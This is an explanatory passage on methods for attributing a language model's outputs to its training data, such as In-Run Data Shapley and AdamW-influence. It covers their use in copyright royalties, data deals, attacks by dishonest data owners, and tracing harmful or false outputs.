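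influence ≈ η_s × (final validation gradient)ᵀ × [Π (I − η_k H_k)] × g_i

The product Π runs over every later update k, where H_k is the Hessian of that update's training loss and I is the identity matrix. It tracks how each update shrinks or otherwise changes the example's original effect. Later examples on the same subject tend to shrink that effect, because the model would have learned much the same thing from them anyway.

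Wang and colleagues compute everything except the validation gradient in advance, working backwards from the last update, and call the result the data value embedding. Its dot product with the gradient of any new test example gives the influence, so the test data need not be known before training. For Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, preparing the embeddings was about 16 times faster than preparing an efficient version of influence functions, and both took about 170 gigabytes of storage. On a small network trained with SGD to recognise handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of actually removing training examples, while those from influence functions barely matched them.

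In the Pythia run, examples from a very brief opening stage had a large influence on the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain that the first updates are large and set the direction of the model's development, while later data on similar subjects displace much of what the model learns in the middle. They adjust the influence values for changes in the learning rate during training.

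When Wang and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley to score texts for their contribution to a model's performance on a mathematical passage, the average scores shrank towards zero as training went on, because each update improved the model less. Examples seen late in training add little immediate improvement, but fewer updates remain to displace their effect.

A separate experiment supports the three-stage account. Wang and colleagues selected training batches whose gradients matched those of validation data. Selecting both in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000, but not in between, gave nearly the same final performance as selecting throughout training. Selecting only in the opening stage, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit.

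Both methods treat the rest of the training data as fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the model's behaviour affects what data it receives next. Removing an example would then change the later data as well as the later updates.

### Correcting for Adam and training order together

The data value embedding also assumes SGD. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., May 2026), which Wang co-authored, identified assuming SGD when a model is trained with AdamW as the largest source of error among mismatches between the formula and the actual training set-up. The paper's corrected method, AdamW-influence, follows an example's effect through AdamW's record of past gradients as well as through the parameters.

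They left an example out of one update, reran the rest of training, and used the result as the ground truth. This is a harder test than one that covers only a single Adam update. The table shows rank correlations with this ground truth, and each range covers three learning rates.

| Model | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
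| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

These results weaken the earlier case for using SGD as a stand-in, at least for estimating effects on the final model. They are not a test of In-Run Data Shapley, which measures something different. Even the corrected method was unreliable for Llama at the highest learning rate, where its correlation was 0.28.

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of updates still to come, so estimates are least reliable for the earliest examples. This is a reason for caution about the large influence that Wang and colleagues found at the start of training. Their batch-selection experiment is stronger evidence of that influence because it does not depend on those estimates.

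The learning rate also matters when developers use small models to choose data for large ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* and found that slight changes in learning rate could reverse a small model's rankings. When they trained the small model at a very low rate, its rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a larger, carefully tuned model.

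Predicting an example's effect through the end of training may not be worthwhile when choosing data during the run. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect a few updates ahead (10 and 5 for two small image networks, and 2 for Llama). In all four of their tests, selecting data by these scores matched or beat selection based on the whole run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but the approximation errors also build up.

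## From contribution scores to copyright, payment and accountability

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues argue that some owners of training texts should receive a share of the proceeds from outputs that look nothing like their work. Copyright disputes over AI often concern outputs that repeat a training text almost word for word, but Wang and colleagues consider resemblance too narrow a test. If a text makes a model better at writing about a subject, its owner has contributed to that writing even when none of the original wording survives. A developer can use a filter to block outputs that closely copy the text, but the model has still learned from it.

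### The paraphrase experiment

Their evidence comes from a test with GPT-2 small. They picked a text from its training set and asked GPT-4 for four versions, each further from the original. The first added a writing instruction before the text, the second paraphrased it, the third paraphrased it more freely, and the fourth was a new piece on a loosely related topic. For a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, the fourth version was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz.

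Wang and colleagues then used each version as validation data and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to it. The table gives the original's average rank.

| Version | In-Run Data Shapley (second-order) | Influence function | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with an instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freer paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

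First-order scores gave almost the same results, with an average rank of 145.6 for the similar topic. In-Run Data Shapley ranked the original in the top 0.05% of texts for a piece that shared little of its wording, while word overlap ranked it far lower. But word overlap came much closer to picking out the original on the freer paraphrase.

These are averages over only three originals: the Wikipedia passage, a CNN article about Barack Obama's election victory, and a Princeton web page about the industrial production of ammonia. With so few, one very poor rank could account for most of the 20,917 average. The new texts also kept more of the originals than the violinist story suggests. For example, the CNN article begins on the morning after Obama's win, its "similar topic" version begins on the morning after a Supreme Court ruling, and both quote a New York Times headline.

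GPT-4, not GPT-2, wrote these texts, and it was given the original each time, so the test guaranteed a connection between the two. The experiment shows that training on a text helped GPT-2 predict a piece that another model had derived from it, but not that the text shaped anything GPT-2 wrote itself. GPT-2 small is also far smaller than current models, which train on far more text about any given topic, so the contribution of a single original may be harder to detect in them.

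### From a high rank to a royalty

A text can rank high and still earn a very small share of a payment. About 140 texts outranked the original on the similar-topic test, and a ranking does not show how far apart the scores are. If 320,000 texts split a dollar equally, each would earn about 0.0003 cents, and a text that contributed a hundred times the average would earn about 0.03 cents.

A text's share of the fall in loss also does not identify what caused an output. The score measures how much training on the text raised the probability that the model gives to a passage, and a text can do that just by teaching grammar or common knowledge. When Wang and colleagues scored texts for a mathematical passage, general web pages contributed positively in the first few updates, but their contribution soon turned negative and then faded to zero. The model might also have produced the same output without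 a high-scoring text, because other texts taught it the same things. Checking this would require retraining the model without the text. In-run scores are a weak substitute because they leave out the text's effects on later updates and use SGD's formula for models trained with Adam.

Even proof of causal influence would not show that the data's owner is entitled to money. Copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas, and the violinist story takes only a general subject from the article about the band. One fairness objection to payment is that human authors learn from other people's books without paying royalties. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models mix past work on a scale no human learner could match, and that the US Copyright Office has treated this as relevant. A contribution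 score cannot settle that disagreement, though it could help divide the money once people agree that influence deserves payment.

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In June 2025 two California judges found for AI companies on fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying, but both tied their decisions to the facts of their cases (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*). In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. In the pending case against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that a market for training licences already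 exists and that harm to it should count against fair use. If courts require licences, developers and copyright owners will have to agree on prices, which contribution scores could inform. Developers will owe no royalties under copyright law if courts decide that training is fair use, even for texts with high scores.

### A royalty scheme for copyright owners

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that developers and owners share revenue by contract. The players are copyright owners, each with a whole collection of works. When a user pays for an output, the utility of a group S of owners depends on how likely a model trained on their works would be to produce that same output:

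U(S) = log [p_S(output) / p_∅(output)]

Here p_S is the probability under the model trained with the group's works, and p_∅ is the probability under a baseline model trained only on public-domain material. Both probabilities are conditional on the user's prompt. An owner's royalty share is the owner's Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero.

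Suppose owner A's works alone make an output four times as likely as under the baseline, owner B's alone make it twice as likely, and both together make it four times as likely. The utilities are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios: 2, 1 and 2. A's Shapley value is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, so A receives 75 cents of every dollar shared among owners and B receives 25. Leave-one-out scores would give B nothing, because B's works add nothing once A's are present.

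The developer also takes a share, and would normally set its size. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating it by treating the developer as another player, without whom no group has any utility. The developer then gets half of the total if the owners' contributions simply add up, but three-quarters if three owners hold identical data. Owners whose work is easy to replace therefore lose out to the developer as well as to each other.

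Wang and colleagues tested the scheme with four or five owners at a time, which let them train a model on different combinations of the owners' data. In the art test, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the baseline model was trained on works by the other artists in WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 works. The artist whose style an image most resembled received the largest share, and when an image mixed styles, the shares were spread among several artists. In a text test, five sections of the Pile served as the owners. For a medical abstract, the section of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and the section of European Parliament proceedings had a negative one.

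These results are as expected, but a simple similarity measure might have produced them too. The experiments do not show that the shares are accurate enough to base payments on.

Another test used logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, when the four owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The owners received almost equal shares, which Wang and colleagues count as a success because no owner benefits disproportionately from an unrelated output. But the scheme would still pay out the whole royalty pool for a logo that had little to do with any of the owners, because each share is a fraction of the owners' combined utility, however low that utility is. A developer could avoid this by shrinking the pool when the combined utility is low.

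The same division weakens the case for Shapley values in particular. Their main advantage over Banzhaf values in a payment scheme is that they add up to the total, but percentages add up to 100% whichever method produced the scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the adding-up requirement loses its meaning here and that other semivalues may work as well. The requirement would matter if utility were an amount of money, but nobody knows how much revenue a model trained on each subset of the data would have earned.

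They expect the scheme to work best with a few owners who each supply a lot of data. An owner with a small collection would receive a tiny share, which random variation in training could obscure. To limit the computation, they suggest calculating shares for a sample of outputs and applying the average shares to all revenue. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty system for AI-generated music, where a developer cannot simply count plays as a streaming service does.

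### What data deals pay for now

Few actual data deals mention sharing revenue with "generators", the people who create the data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Wang co-wrote, collected 73 publicly disclosed deals. Only six do, and only one of those has a public figure, of $2,500. Fifteen deals without revenue sharing had disclosed amounts, totalling $677.3 million. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

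Jia and colleagues blame three problems that reinforce one another. Records of who made the data get lost, individual creators have little bargaining power against platforms and AI companies, and buyers usually pay a flat fee regardless of how useful the data turns out to be. Their sample probably overrepresents large, English-language and American deals, and many contracts are secret, so the totals are only a rough guide to the market.

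Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace in which developers would first test samples of data on small models to predict how much each dataset would help with a task. Owners of useful data would form a temporary union, the predicted improvement would help set the price, and the members could divide the proceeds by Shapley value. These scores would estimate the data's usefulness before the sale, whereas In-Run Data Shapley measures contributions during training. Jia and colleagues have not run a pilot, and they expect prices to stay low for data that many people could supply, which may include most individual writers' work.

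Wührl and colleagues mention at least one experiment with revenue sharing and at least one AI search service whose business model includes it. But a company can share revenue without contribution scores, for example by paying for each work or each citation.

According to Wang's CV, Google, where Wang was a student researcher, has integrated In-Run Data Shapley into its data work for frontier AI. The CV also lists PISTIS, an EU-funded project to build platforms for trading data, as having adopted a 2023 technical note by Wang and Jia in its technical design. That note concerns data values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, so it is not evidence that In-Run Data Shapley works for language models. Both claims rest on Wang's own account, and Wang does not say in either case that anyone has paid data owners according to contribution scores.

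### Who can compute the scores, and when

In-Run Data Shapley calculates contributions to particular validation texts during training, so the developer has to choose those texts in advance. This makes it a poor fit for the royalty scheme, which pays for outputs that users request after the model is finished, and makes it hard to investigate a harmful output that nobody foresaw. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the scores later. They warn that the result can depend heavily on which copies the developer saves, and that it is unclear which to choose. Wang's data value embedding accepts new test examples after training but requires a lot of storage.

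The calculation also requires the training data, the order in which the model saw it and the model's parameters at each update. For a commercial model, only the developer has all of these, and Wührl and colleagues note that commercial services do not disclose what data they trained on. An owner would therefore have to trust a score calculated by the company that owes the money. The developer's choice of validation data also affects who gets paid. Validation data made up of medical questions would favour medical publishers, and an owner without access to it could not check whether the choice was reasonable.

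Owners can also cheat. Wang and colleagues assume honest owners in their royalty scheme, but warn that an owner might submit copies or AI-generated images to gain a larger share. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests subtler methods. Its first author is Xinhe Wang of the University of Michigan, not Jiachen T. Wang. In its scenario, a developer periodically updates a model and, for each validation example, pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 highest-scoring training examples.

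In their first attack, a dishonest owner knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains the model. The owner trains imitation models and makes small changes to images so that they score higher on those models. Across the image tests, this raised the owner's share of payments to between 2.06 and 4.56 times its original level.

For the second attack, the owner only needs to be able to query the developer's existing model. The owner alters examples to make the model less confident about the correct answer. This makes the examples unusual, and many attribution methods give unusual examples high scores. Payments to the owner rose to between 185% and 644% of their original level. In the most extreme case, an owner who supplied about 1% of the images increased their share of the payments from about 1% to 6.3%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

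Xinhe Wang and colleagues tested influence functions, retraining-based Data Shapley and TRAK, a method that estimates influence from compressed gradients. Retraining-based Data Shapley was vulnerable to both attacks, which raised payments to 286% and 195% of their original level. The only test on text used TRAK and the second attack, which raised payments to 263% of the original level.

They did not test In-Run Data Shapley, but there is reason to expect it to be vulnerable. The first attack finds its changes by maximising the dot product of training and validation gradients on the imitation models, and first-order In-Run Data Shapley adds up the same kind of dot product during training. An attacker would still have to predict how the gradients behave over a whole run. The attack might also affect a scheme that paid every owner in proportion to their score differently from one that pays only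 for the top 100.

### Tracing harmful and false outputs

Attribution could also help a developer find the training examples behind a dangerous or false answer. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers both this use and choosing training data. They found that no method was best on every task and that simpler techniques sometimes beat attribution. They did not test In-Run Data Shapley.

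For harmful outputs, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones at the top, with 1 as a perfect score. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, scored 0.627. When the harmless data included polite refusals of dangerous requests, its score fell to 0.372 because it failed to distinguish conversations that looked alike but had opposite intentions. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. On this test, the classifier was the better choice for a developer who wants to remove unsafe conversations.

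Attribution was more useful for tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that searching for matching words would not be enough. On the same Llama model, the best gradient method found about 63% of the supporting texts within its top 50 results, and word overlap found 31%. But the method did no better than comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which Jiao and colleagues class as a non-attribution baseline.

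The plain gradient dot product, the method in the benchmark most similar to In-Run Data Shapley, found only 23% of the supporting texts on that model. Methods that compare only the directions of the gradients, ignoring their length, were generally more reliable. In-run scores add up dot products throughout training, which might make them more accurate, but the benchmark provides no evidence on this.

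Finding an influential text may not give people what they want from attribution. Wührl and colleagues give the examples of a novelist who would allow training in return for payment and an academic who would let models use papers for free but wants citations. Users want to check claims and avoid plagiarising. Methods that measure causal influence, such as Wang's, can return texts with no visible connection to the output, which give little help to someone checking a fact. A search for similar texts may find a good source that the model never relied on.

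Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that creators, users and companies negotiate separately for each use of a model. The parties would first agree on what attribution is for, then on what to attribute and how to measure it. Better measurements would make contributions easier to compare, but Wührl and colleagues doubt that this would correct the imbalance of power. Even large publishers have little leverage if AI companies can simply train on their work without a licence.
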